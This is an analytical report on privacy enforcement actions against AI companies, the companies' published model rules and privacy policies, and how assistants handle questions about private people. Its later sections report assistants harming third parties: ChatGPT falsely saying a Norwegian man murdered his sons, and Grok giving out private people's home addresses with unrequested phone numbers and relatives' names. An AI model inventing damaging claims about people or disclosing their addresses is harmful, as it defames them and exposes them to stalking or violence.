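The table lists the main data protection actions against AI companies since 2023 and the people each remedy covered. DeepSeek is a Chinese developer whose free chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025.

| Action | Whom the remedy covered | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Italy restricts ChatGPT, 2023 | People in Italy | Italy lifted it after four weeks |
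| Italy fines OpenAI, 2024 | Nobody directly, apart from a public information campaign in Italy | A court annulled the decision in March 2026 |
| Ireland and Meta's AI training, 2024 | Users in the EU and European Economic Area (EEA) | Meta resumed in May 2025 with changes |
| Brazil suspends Meta's AI training, 2024 | People in Brazil, including non-users | Brazil lifted it in August 2024, with conditions |
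| Ireland takes X to court over Grok, 2024 | Users in the EU and EEA | X's commitment is permanent |
| Italy restricts DeepSeek, 2025 | Users in Italy | Still in force in March 2026 |
| South Korea and DeepSeek, 2025 | People in South Korea | Downloads resumed in April 2025 |
| Belgium orders changes to a chatbot app, 2026 | The app's users | The company has until March 2027 |
| Ireland and training on private messages, 2026 | Probably people in Europe | Companies have made commitments |

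### Italy's restriction of ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and, in some cases, payment details. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation in response to press reports of the bug, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On 30 March it ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante's president issued the order as an emergency measure, and the other members ratified it on 8 April, according to *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023).

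OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government and stop offering ChatGPT in the country, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023). The order protected people in Italy whose data OpenAI processed, whether or not they used ChatGPT, but OpenAI responded by blocking users in Italy.

The Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023) set conditions for lifting the restriction, giving OpenAI until 30 April to address transparency, the rights of users and non-users, and the legal basis for training on users' data. ChatGPT returned on 28 April with several changes. Lewis Silkin's *At the speed of AI* (2023), a law firm's note, describes a page OpenAI published to explain to users and non-users how it used personal data in training. OpenAI also introduced age checks and a way for people in Europe to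 object to their data being used for training. It told the authority that people could have inaccurate information about them erased, but that it could not yet correct the information.

Some of the changes reached people outside Europe. ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) reports a statement from the authority that OpenAI gave the new information to European users and non-users and "in some cases, also non-European users". A company would probably publish one explanation for everyone because telling more people how training works takes almost no extra effort. The right to object was expressly limited to Europe. This resembles the pattern that Frankenreiter found in websites' privacy policies.

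Regulators also responded differently to the bug. In July 2023 South Korea's regulator fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, less than €3,000, for not promptly reporting that the bug had exposed the data of 687 users in the country. The month before, Japan's regulator had warned OpenAI not to collect sensitive data for training without consent, but had imposed no penalty.

### The €15 million fine and its annulment

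Italy's investigation continued after ChatGPT returned. In its decision of 2 November 2024, which it published that December, the authority fined OpenAI €15 million. The Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court that heard OpenAI's challenge, lists the alleged violations:

- failing to notify the authority of the March 2023 breach
- failing to show that it had identified a legal basis for training before it started
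- inadequate information in its privacy policy
- no system for checking users' ages
- failing to run the public information campaign that the authority had ordered in April 2023

The decision also required a new six-month campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and on 18 March 2026 it annulled the whole decision.

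The court considered only which authority could act, not whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company established in the EU deals mainly with one lead authority, in the country of its main establishment, even when it handles data across the EU. OpenAI had no European establishment when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. It set up an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, which Ireland's Data Protection Commission formally recognised on 15 February 2024. By then Italy had opened its penalty proceedings but had not decided them.

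Italy's authority argued that it could still punish violations that had ended by that date, and it had sent Ireland the file on those that were continuing. The Tribunale di Roma rejected this distinction, relying on a 2019 EDPB opinion. The judge held that the case had to move to Ireland as long as no authority had made a final decision. Other national authorities had already sent their files on OpenAI there.

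Lawyers disagree about what happens next. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), an Italian law firm's analysis, expects the Irish authority to take up the allegations. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a critical commentary, doubts that it can, because a lead authority's powers come from the company's establishment in its country, and the conduct ended before Ireland recognised one. If the commentary is right, a company could launch in Europe, break the law and escape every pending fine by opening an office. The judge assumes that Ireland can continue a transferred case, and the 2019 opinion supports this, but nobody has tested that assumption on violations that had already ended. Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026), a timeline of the case, still listed nothing after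 the annulment in November 2026.

The annulment left very little formal enforcement over ChatGPT's launch. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that authorities in Spain, Poland, France and Germany also opened investigations in 2023, but none had published a final decision on the launch by March 2026. Italy fined another chatbot company, Luka, €5 million in 2025 over its companion app Replika, partly for lacking a legal basis and effective age checks.

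Neither the fine nor its annulment establishes whether OpenAI trained ChatGPT illegally. The emergency restriction led to changes in ChatGPT within a month, while the fine took another year and a half and has led to no visible changes so far.

### False statements about people

The campaign group noyb has used the GDPR's accuracy principle against assistants that invent facts. In April 2024 it complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. OpenAI had replied that it could not correct the date, and that blocking it would also block other information about the person. The Austrian authority passed the complaint to Ireland's that September.

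A second complaint concerned a much more damaging error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who is not a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this was true, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. In March 2025 noyb asked Norway's authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust the model, and to fine the company. By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the false claims, though noyb argued that they might remain in the model's parameters. No authority appears to have ruled on either complaint.

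The two remedies noyb discussed differ in reach. A company can limit an output filter to Norway, but adjusting the model itself corrects the output in every country that uses it. A correction that stops at the border would make little sense for someone falsely accused of murder, and there is no competing public interest in the false claim. A worldwide remedy is therefore much easier to justify for false statements than for true but old ones.

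An American court took a very different approach when the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that someone had accused Walters of embezzlement. In May 2025 the Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. It found that, given ChatGPT's warnings about errors, a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact. It also found that Walters had not shown OpenAI was at fault and had suffered no damage. Under the GDPR, a person can demand the correction of inaccurate data without proving fault or damage. So far, though, that advantage has made little practical difference, and neither Holmen nor Walters has won an order against OpenAI.

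### Meta, X and the data that goes into training

In 2024 Meta planned to train its AI models on public posts from Facebook and Instagram. In June the Irish data protection authority persuaded it to pause the plan across the EU and EEA. In July Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to suspend the use of personal data for AI training in Brazil, with a fine of 50,000 reais for each day it failed to comply. The ANPD took the preliminary view that Meta lacked a suitable legal ground, had explained the change badly, had made it too hard to object and had not protected children's data properly. The order also covered the data of people who did not use Meta's services but appeared in other people's posts.

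Brazil lifted the suspension at the end of August, after Meta promised to notify users, provide a simpler objection form that non-users could also use, and exclude the data of anyone under 18 for the time being. In Europe the pause lasted almost a year. When Meta resumed training in May 2025, it had improved its notices and objection forms and added safeguards such as removing identifying details and filtering outputs, according to Cross-Border Data Forum. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* notes that the plan excluded private posts. That same month a court in Cologne refused a German consumer group's request for an emergency injunction, taking the provisional view that Meta could rely on legitimate interests. Both regulators ended up allowing the training with conditions, under separate laws and after separate negotiations.

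X did not pause voluntarily at first, and in August 2024 the Irish authority asked the country's High Court to stop it from training Grok on Europeans' public posts. This was the first time a lead authority had used such powers against AI. X then agreed to stop permanently, and the authority ended the case. Engadget's *X won't train Grok on EU users' public posts* reports that the commitment covers users in the EU and EEA. The authority has since opened formal inquiries into X, including one on sexualised images made with Grok. IDPC's *Irish Data Protection Commission opens investigation into X* (2026), a notice from Malta's authority, says that inquiry concerns people in the EU and EEA.

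These cases complicate the prediction that European rules would spread through training data. Meta and X could leave out Europeans' posts and use the resulting model everywhere, because they know roughly where their account holders live. Text scraped from the web is much harder to filter this way. A newspaper article about an old conviction is not labeled with the country where the defendant now lives, and leaving out European newspapers would not remove every article about Europeans.

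The dispute over Meta also led the Irish authority to request the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, which is guidance and doesn't order any company to act. Under the opinion, a developer that wants to treat a model as anonymous has to show that the chance of anyone extracting personal data from the model, or getting it through ordinary queries, is insignificant.

Under the opinion, if a developer trained a model unlawfully and the model still contains personal data, later use of the model may also be unlawful. Another company that adopts the model should check how the developer trained it. If the developer made the model truly anonymous before using it, the earlier violation should not affect its later use. Authorities can order a developer to delete the unlawfully used data or, if nothing less is enough, the model.

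An order to delete a model would take the assistant away from users on every continent, even if the authority meant to protect only people in Europe, so the authority would need a very strong reason for it. The US Federal Trade Commission made a similar order on a smaller scale in 2021, when it required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete face recognition algorithms that the company had built with pictures from users it had misled. No European authority appears to have ordered a developer to delete a large language model.

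Belgium's data protection authority, the Autorité de protection des données (APD), has already applied the distinction between ordinary and sensitive data to an app that lets people create personalised chatbots. It published its decision on 17 November 2026 and summarised it in *L'APD ordonnne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD*. The APD found that the company could rely on legitimate interests to train its model on ordinary conversations, because users could reasonably expect this and the company had safeguards. For conversations about matters such as health, sexual orientation or religion, the company needed users' explicit consent, which it did not have.

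If the company does not comply within four months, it must pay €1,000 a day for each of two failures. The parties have 30 days to appeal. The order protects users who reveal sensitive facts about themselves. It is less clear how the company should handle a user's description of a friend's illness, since the friend has not consented.

### DeepSeek

At the end of January 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, restricted the processing of Italian users' data by the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek. The companies had told the Garante that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The chatbot had been downloaded millions of times within days (Garante, 2026). The restriction was still in force in March 2026, and Cross-Border Data Forum describes the service as effectively excluded from the Italian market.

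South Korea resolved its dispute faster. DeepSeek stopped new downloads there in February 2025 on the regulator's advice, although people who already had the app could keep using it. The regulator later found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without consent. The data included users' prompts, which went to a firm affiliated with ByteDance, TikTok's owner. DeepSeek stopped sending the prompts, published a Korean privacy policy and returned to the app stores in April.

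DeepSeek cooperated in Korea, but in Italy it at first denied that the law applied to it. That probably explains most of the difference between the two regulators' responses, and they may not have disagreed much about privacy. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models and run them on their own computers, and neither regulator's order against the Chinese companies affects those copies or any personal data in their parameters.

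*Establish, Then Escape?* reports that about a dozen European authorities investigated DeepSeek in parallel because it had no European establishment and therefore no lead authority. A company that opens an office in Dublin can deal mostly with one regulator. The country where a company settles therefore affects who enforces the EU's norms, even though they are nominally the same in every member state.

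### Ireland's supervision of AI companies

Many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the most important European regulator for AI. Most of its work never leads to an order. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026), a report by the regulator, describes voluntary supervision in which companies show it a product before launching it on the European market. Officials can then ask for changes while the design is still easy to alter.

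Between 2021 and 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission dealt with companies on about 180 AI products and services. The companies included Apple, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and X, and most of the engagements ended in recommendations (Data Protection Commission, 2026). AI accounted for 25% of the commission's dealings with companies, and 79% of those AI dealings involved generative AI, according to a deputy commissioner quoted by Linkomies in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*.

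The most common difficulty seems to be telling people what happens to their data. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* that transparency problems came up in 72% of the supervision team's decisions. Some companies had withheld information for reasons they thought legitimate, such as keeping fraudsters from learning how a detection system worked. The authority insists that companies inform people before processing starts, using a notice that people can find. Informing users this way is difficult, and informing a stranger whose name appears in a user's inbox is harder.

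These figures measure regulatory activity, not how well the companies behave. A company can follow a recommendation fully, partly or not at all, and the authority has an interest in presenting its approach as a success. But recommendations may have prevented problems that don't appear in a list of fines. For example, after Irish and Dutch officials intervened, LinkedIn agreed to limit the amount and kind of user data it would use for AI training (Owen and Verbraeken, *LinkedIn will limit the volume and nature of user data*).

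### The Irish statement of 4 December 2026

The Data Protection Commission's newest intervention concerns AI agents that can read private messages. In its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), the commission says it has spent recent weeks raising "critical data protection concerns" with several global technology companies, which it does not name. An agent connected to a user's email or direct messages gains access to some of the user's most private information on an unprecedented scale. It can also read messages from other people, who probably do not know that the agent exists or that it may process their data.

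Several of the companies had planned to train their AI models on data taken from private messages through an agent or a similar personalised tool, but have now given the authority "clear commitments" not to. The authority considers such training "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users" and contrary to the GDPR. It promises to check that the companies keep these commitments, and to take further action if necessary.

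In its statement, the authority treats sensitive data separately. It says that connecting an agent to an app that holds health information, for example, creates significant risks, and that companies may train on such data only if they comply fully with the GDPR. Several companies have committed not to use sensitive data for training, but the authority is still discussing this and other issues with them. The authority also reminds people that they can opt out of AI training, but someone who has only emailed a user has no account in which to do so.

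The statement does not specify whether the commitments apply outside Europe. Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge to not train AI* reports that the companies agreed not to train on private communications "in Europe". A limit to Europe is the most likely reading, because the authority negotiated as lead regulator for the EU and EEA, and the earlier commitments from Meta and X had the same limits. But nobody outside the talks can confirm it, because neither the companies' names nor the text of their promises is public. A company might also have dropped the plan everywhere.

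Even a commitment limited to Europe must specify what ties a message to Europe, because an email can have a sender in one country and a recipient in another. Suppose a woman in Dublin writes to her brother in Texas about her divorce, and he has connected an AI agent to his inbox. If the commitment depends on where the account holder lives, the company could train on her message. If it covers the data of everyone in Europe, the company would have to recognise her message among her brother's other mail. The simplest way to protect her would be to leave all private messages out of training, wherever the account holder lives.

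The commitments also cover only training. An agent that reads the brother's inbox can still use his sister's message while carrying out his instructions, and could mention her divorce to someone else. The authority has said it will keep examining other data protection issues with agents.

### Countries without a strong regulator

Nearly all these actions come from places with a large market and an authority that has the staff and legal powers to confront a global company. Many of the 144 countries that the IAPP counts as having privacy laws have neither. If a country has never taken action against an assistant, its people may have no complaints, its law may permit what the company does, or its regulator may have too few staff to act. Enforcement records alone don't show which explanation is correct, or whether the companies that dropped their plans in Europe are training on private messages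 in Kenya or Peru.

Brazil and South Korea show that a regulator outside Europe can win changes for its own people. A smaller country has less bargaining power because a company loses little by leaving its market. Under localization, people's protection may therefore depend more on their regulator's bargaining power than on their society's views on privacy. A company that wanted to respect local norms would have to follow them even where enforcement was unlikely.

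The actions also do not settle the conviction case. They concern training, notices, age checks, transfers abroad and false statements, and none required an assistant to refuse an accurate answer about a private person's past. The closest precedent is still *Google v CNIL*, which concerned links rather than written answers.

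## What AI companies' published rules say

For now, AI companies mostly decide whether an assistant may repeat someone's old criminal conviction. Their behaviour specifications and usage policies cover what a model may tell users about other people and what users may ask it to do. Their privacy policies cover what the companies do with the data they hold, much of which comes from their own users.

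A company can locate its users much more easily than the strangers they ask about, so it has good reason to write its rules for user data region by region and a single worldwide set of rules for the model. The large developers' documents mostly fit this pattern, but some of their worldwide rules closely follow European law, and some of their rules for the model depend on local law.

### OpenAI's rule on information about people

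The *Model Spec* has a rule, headed "Protect people's privacy", against giving out private or sensitive information, even if it is online. The October 2025 version gives public figures less protection, allowing the model to share information about them that is generally available and unlikely to cause harm. For example, it can give out a public official's office phone number but not their personal number.

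The rule covers what the model learned in training and what it finds with tools such as web search, but not personal data that the user supplies. The assistant should refuse a landlord who asks about an applicant's record, but should summarize the fifteen-year-old article if the landlord uploads it and asks for a summary. Some exception like this is unavoidable, since without it an assistant could not help anyone answer a letter from their sister. The exception is harder to apply to an agent that opens the user's inbox, because the messages belong to the user but the agent reaches them through a tool.

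The rule is short and leaves a lot to the model's judgment. It has no list of sensitive categories like the GDPR's, and no period after which published information becomes private again. In the conviction case it probably leads to a refusal, because the convicted person is not a public figure and could lose a home as a result of the answer. But a model could answer on the grounds that the result of a public trial was never private, and the rule's wording does not clearly exclude that reading.

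OpenAI issued a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. OpenAI therefore reorganised the document around five values, which include minimising harm and staying faithful to what people intend. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the new version also adds principles on social norms and a section on how models should use memories, earlier conversations and information from tools.

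The section on memory matters for third parties because an assistant that remembers a user also remembers the people that user has talked about. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new text with the old and describes several pages of instructions on context. The model should use what it knows about a user to adapt its answers, but should not overgeneralise from it, let it override the details of a request, or reveal private information. An agent following these instructions should hesitate before telling John's manager about his job search.

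Mowshowitz considers the two versions similar in philosophy and practice, but two of the changes he lists affect privacy. One is to the stated purpose of "root" rules, which no user or business can override. In the older version, OpenAI (2025) described these rules as mostly preventing catastrophic risks, direct physical harm, violations of law and attempts to undermine the order of authority among instructions. The new text puts more emphasis on "exposing private personal information or violating applicable laws". Mowshowitz dislikes the change, though it makes privacy a more prominent reason for having absolute rules. It also makes local law more prominent, because the same rule refers to different laws in Stockholm and São Paulo.

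The other change concerns a principle that agents should control and communicate the side effects of what they do, which OpenAI added in September 2025, according to its release notes. The October 2026 version moves this principle from root level to user level, so the user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz reports an assessment from Anthropic's model Claude Opus that the move makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. But the user is often the wrong person to hold this power when the side effects fall on third parties. For example, if an agent discloses a friend's divorce while arranging a dinner, the disclosure affects the friend, who cannot instruct the agent. The separate privacy rule should still protect the friend as long as it stays at root level, at least against disclosure of information that the user did not supply.

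### What OpenAI will change for a particular country

OpenAI's *Model Spec* has had separate principles for users aged 13 to 17 since December 2025. OpenAI's revision notes up to August 2026 mention no separate principles for any country. OpenAI states its commitments on localization in two documents, with different wording in each.

In the October 2025 specification, OpenAI promises that localization will never override any principle above the lowest level of authority, "except as it relates to legal compliance". In its February 2026 post on localization, OpenAI promises that localization "will not override the binding rules throughout the Model Spec" and mentions no exception. The later promise is stricter if read literally, but the post is probably a loose summary of the specification and the exception probably still applies, because OpenAI also explains in the post how ChatGPT will mark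 content that the law requires it to omit. Mowshowitz also found that the section containing the exception, "red-line principles", was unchanged in October 2026.

The exception matters only where local law is stricter than OpenAI's privacy rule, in which case the assistant refuses more often. A looser law changes nothing, so a user in Texas should get the same refusal about an old conviction as a user in Lyon. In the terms of the set model, this is a single norm set with local prohibitions added, and ChatGPT may disclose only what both OpenAI's rule and the local law permit. Neither document specifies a connecting factor, but "local" most naturally means the user's country, since OpenAI adapts its products for different markets.

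The hard case would be a legal requirement to disclose, such as a government order that assistants name the people in photographs of a demonstration. The legal exception, read on its own, could let that order override the privacy rule. But another red-line principle, which applies to every deployment, commits OpenAI never to let its models facilitate persecution or mass surveillance, so the company should refuse the order or leave the market. Under the specification, the model should also do nothing when two root-level principles conflict, so if obeying the law conflicted with protecting privacy, it would not disclose the names.

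OpenAI promises to tell users what type of information the law has made ChatGPT omit. This works for a banned film or a disputed border, but it is difficult with personal data, because naming the type of information often reveals the secret. If ChatGPT answered that "information about this person's criminal record has been omitted under European law", a landlord would learn almost everything he wanted to know.

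Google faced the same problem after the *Google Spain* ruling. In Europe, it shows a notice on searches for most names saying that it may have removed results under data protection law, whether or not it has, so readers can't infer anything about a particular person from the notice. ChatGPT could similarly answer every question about a private person's criminal record with the same sentence, even when there is no record. That would protect people better than a specific notice, but it would satisfy the promise only loosely, because the user would not learn whether the answer left anything out.

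In the February post, OpenAI also says that localization may affect an answer's language or tone but cannot change "the substance or balance of facts presented". A company that wanted to respect local privacy norms beyond what the law demands would have to change which facts it presents. If OpenAI keeps to this wording, an Indian version of ChatGPT could become more reticent about caste only if Indian law required it or the general privacy rule already covered caste, not just because Indian users thought it should. The general rule may well cover caste, since it makes privacy depend partly on context. Local norms would then affect ChatGPT through the model's own judgment, and no country's version would have a written rule that its citizens could inspect.

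These promises about localization and openness cover only the products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers. OpenAI encourages businesses that build on its models to follow the same practices but does not require it. A bank in Jakarta could therefore add its own instructions about what its chatbot may disclose without telling its customers. The bank still could not override the root rule on privacy.

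### Privacy among the values in Claude's constitution

Anthropic takes a different approach in the constitution for its model Claude, which it published in January 2026. The constitution includes privacy and freedom from undue surveillance in an unranked list of values that Claude has to weigh when they conflict, alongside access to information, creativity and the protection of vulnerable groups. Privacy violations are not on its short list of things Claude must never do, such as helping to build biological weapons. The constitution has no separate privacy rules for particular countries. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the October revision probably widened the gap.

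The constitution lists factors for Claude to weigh when its help could cause harm, including how likely and severe the harm is, how vulnerable the people involved are, and how much Claude's help adds to what is already freely available. In the conviction case, the newspaper report is online, which favours answering, but the applicant has not consented and losing a flat is a serious harm. Anthropic also suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the best policy for all of them. When a question gives no context and asks about a named private person's record, those people include landlords, journalists and jealous ex-partners, so a cautious answer seems best. It could explain how to consult court records without naming the offence.

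Because Claude weighs the circumstances, it could reach different answers about people in Sweden and Germany without a written rule for either country. This is an advantage over a fixed list of sensitive categories, which would miss caste in Chennai. But it also makes Claude's answers harder to predict. A person with a conviction can't tell from the constitution whether Claude will discuss it, and neither can a regulator.

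Anthropic's constitution for Claude protects users more firmly than it protects the people they ask about. A business that builds on Claude can restrict and adjust Claude's behaviour, but cannot make it facilitate clearly illegal actions against users, including unauthorised data collection and privacy violations. For people outside the conversation, the constitution relies on Claude's general consideration for their interests. Anthropic's usage policy gives them some further protection by forbidding users to violate privacy rights as the applicable laws define them, so it forbids different things in California and Brazil.

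Critics at Oxford have objected that the constitution does not mention human rights. OpenAI, by contrast, describes human safety and human rights as "paramount" to its mission. The difference probably matters most when a government's demands are abusive. A company that has committed to human rights can be held to an outside standard backed by treaties and decades of interpretation, whereas it could more easily reinterpret values it chose itself. The omission matters much less in the conviction case, because privacy and access to information are both human rights, and a model trained on the treaties would still have to weigh them against each other.

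### Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek

Other developers put most of their rules about third parties in usage policies, which govern what users may do. These policies are weaker evidence of how the model behaves. A ban on stalking lets a company close a stalker's account, but it doesn't show whether the assistant would have answered the stalker's question.

Google's generative AI policy applies to users everywhere. It forbids tracking people without their consent and violating their privacy rights, for instance by using personal data without "legally-required" consent. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, or when substantial benefits to the public outweigh the harm. These resemble the public-interest exceptions in data protection laws, but Google decides when to grant them.

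Meta's policy for its downloadable Llama 4 models (2025) also refers to local law. Users may not collect, disclose or infer private or sensitive information about people unless they have obtained the right to do so under applicable law. Read literally, the rule restricts users very little where privacy law is weak. Someone who uses Llama to profile strangers from public posts could break the policy in Germany but comply with it in Texas.

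Under the same policy, individuals who live in the EU and companies based there are not granted the rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. People in the EU may still use products that others build with the models. Like Italy's ban on ChatGPT, the restriction does little to protect the people whose data is processed, since a developer in Singapore can still use the models to analyse photographs of people in Madrid.

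The acceptable use policy of xAI, Grok's developer, forbids violating a person's privacy or right of publicity but defines neither term. The company covers its European legal duties in a separate addendum to its privacy policy. The division between global rules for output and regional rules for data is very clear in xAI's policies, though mainly because the global rule is so brief.

DeepSeek stores users' data in China, according to its privacy policy, and its terms of use apply the law of mainland China. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require companies that offer such services to the public in China to respect people's privacy and personal information rights, but do not apply to services offered only abroad. Chinese users therefore have a legal rule about what a model may generate, unlike OpenAI's users, who have a rule the company wrote for itself.

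### OpenAI's European and general privacy policies

OpenAI has one privacy policy for the EEA, Switzerland and the United Kingdom and another for most of the rest of the world. The table compares the 2025 versions.

| Clause | European policy | General policy |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible company | OpenAI's Irish subsidiary for the EEA and Switzerland, its American company for the UK | The American company |
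| Legal basis | Gives a legal ground for each purpose | Lists purposes without legal grounds |
| Ground for training | Legitimate interests | None given |
| Rights | Access, correction, deletion, transfer, restriction and objection | A similar list, which applies "depending on where you live" |
| Complaints | To the user's data protection authority | To an authority where local law provides for it |
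| Training on consumer conversations | On by default, with an opt-out | On by default, with an opt-out |

The clauses on legal grounds differ because the GDPR requires a company to tell people which ground it relies on, while most American state laws have no such grounds. Both policies list roughly the same rights. Europeans can rely on theirs as law, but a user elsewhere first has to find out whether a local statute provides the right. A user in a country without a privacy law may have only the rights OpenAI chooses to grant.

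Surprisingly, OpenAI gives users everywhere the same default and the same opt-out for model training, although it cites a legal ground only to Europeans. The opt-out probably became global because one setting is easier to build and explain than several, and a company that offers it in France gains little by withholding it in Chile. Anthropic did much the same in 2025, when it asked its consumer users whether it could train on their conversations.

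Under both policies, people can also ask OpenAI to correct false information that ChatGPT gives about them, though OpenAI warns that a correction may not be technically possible. If OpenAI responds by blocking the person's name, as it seems to have done for Guido Scorza, the block applies worldwide.

Google varies its use of data more sharply by region. Its terms for the Gemini API, the interface through which developers use its models, allow the company to use what people submit to the free service to improve its products. Developers in the EEA, Switzerland and the UK who use the free service get the same terms as paying customers, under which Google does not use their prompts this way. Suppose two students, one in Milan and one in Manila, each send a free request containing a friend's medical history. Google may use only the Manila request to improve its products, so the protection each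 friend gets depends on where the student is.

### How the policies have changed

The regional parts of these documents have grown. For *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, Tao and colleagues (2025) collected 74 successive privacy policies and 115 supplementary ones from 11 providers in five countries, up to August 2025. They extracted more than 3,000 sentence-level edits and compared their dates with those of events such as product launches and regulators' actions.

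The edits were concentrated in the clauses on what a company collects from its users and the clauses for people in particular countries or groups. Product launches and regulatory action mainly drove the changes. Coverage of practices specific to language models also varied by region. This supports the view that companies localize their data rules when a regulator gives them reason to, and it fits the pattern of European and Korean enforcement. Tao and colleagues also found that the policies were longer than those for other software, required a college reading level and remained vague. A longer regional section may therefore meet a statute's requirements without helping anyone it covers.

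The study covers only 11 providers, so it offers little evidence about smaller companies, and a company can change its wording without changing its practices. But companies outside AI have moved in the same direction. The online marketplace eBay has described replacing a single global privacy standard with plans for each jurisdiction. A marketplace can do this fairly easily because most people whose data it holds have accounts and delivery addresses, unlike the strangers an AI assistant's users ask about.

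### European law in worldwide rules

Some rules that apply to everyone follow European law closely. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid a set of practices in every country, including:

- building facial recognition databases without people's consent
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their personal traits or a profile

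These closely match prohibitions that took effect in February 2025 under Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, including the exception for medical and safety reasons. An employer in Ohio who wants to use OpenAI's models to monitor whether staff look unhappy is thus subject to a European rule. Here the Brussels effect works much as Bradford predicts. Few customers need these uses, so banning them everywhere costs OpenAI less than enforcing different rules in different markets.

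In October 2025 Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalise their content and advertisements, but initially not in the EU, the UK or South Korea. It added that it does not show advertisements based on conversations about religion, sexual orientation, political views, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. These topics cover most of the GDPR's special categories of data, and Meta was applying them in countries where the GDPR does not apply.

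This protects many users better than their own law does, including people in California who discuss politics. But because the list is borrowed, it has the same gaps as the original. Meta's assurance about advertising explicitly covers a user in Chennai who tells its AI about union meetings, but it covers one who mentions caste only if Meta treats caste as ethnic origin.

### How far a published rule predicts behaviour

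Departing from the two types of document also has different consequences for a company. A false statement in a privacy policy can lead to legal action, even in the United States, where the Federal Trade Commission penalises companies for deceiving consumers about their data. A behaviour specification, by contrast, describes an aim. OpenAI's production models "do not yet fully reflect" the *Model Spec*, and Cornelißen notes that only using the models can show how closely they follow it. If ChatGPT reveals a private person's conviction, OpenAI has fallen short of its aim, but whether it has also broken the law depends on the country.

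Published rules are also incomplete. OpenAI says its public specification may not include every detail but is fully consistent with the behaviour the company intends. The detailed policies underlying it could define "sensitive" using European categories, American ones or neither. Privacy policies, by contrast, are too broad, because lawyers write them to cover everything a company might want to do. A clause that permits training on uploaded photographs does not prove the company has trained on any.

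Even an accurate specification would omit some of the controls on an assistant's answers. The filter that stopped ChatGPT from writing "David Mayer" was not in the *Model Spec*, and someone who read only a company's documents might never learn of a similar filter that applied in only one country. To find one, researchers have to ask an assistant the same questions from several countries and compare the answers.

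## What assistants on the market have been seen to do

Journalists and campaigners have tested how assistants answer questions about private people, mostly in the United States. Users have found names that ChatGPT would not write, and companies have said in launch announcements which features they are withholding from which regions. The evidence is patchy, but some of it bears directly on whether an assistant's privacy norms differ between countries.

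### Requests for home addresses

In late 2025 xAI's assistant Grok appeared to post an American internet personality's home address on X, according to Wilkins, in *Grok Appears to Have Doxxed Dave Portnoy’s Home Address*. Futurism, the technology news site that published the story, then tested whether Grok would do the same to people who were not famous. Dupré, in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, describes how the testers gave the free web version the names of 33 private people. Some prompts were just a first name, a last name and the word "address". The results were:

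- ten current home addresses
- seven home addresses that were out of date
- four work addresses
- about a dozen answers with details of the wrong people, often a list of people with similar names
- one flat refusal

These counts add up to 34, so they are approximate or one answer fell into two groups. In about half the cases, Grok gave an address where the person lived or had once lived. It often added unrequested details such as phone numbers, email addresses and relatives' names. The wrong answers could also be dangerous, since they might send an angry ex-partner to the home of someone uninvolved in the dispute.

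ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all declined similar requests, citing privacy. Dupré does not say how many names the testers tried on each, so we can't tell how often those three would answer such requests. The contrast with Grok, which answered, is still large, and the law can't explain it because the companies were operating under the same American laws.

Grok seems to have taken at least some of the addresses from data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. Data brokers' websites "generally don't violate federal privacy laws", Dupré writes, and California's privacy statute excludes much information that is already lawfully public. Some American laws protect the addresses of particular people, such as judges. But a website could lawfully publish most of the other addresses that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude withheld, so those refusals came from the companies' own norms.

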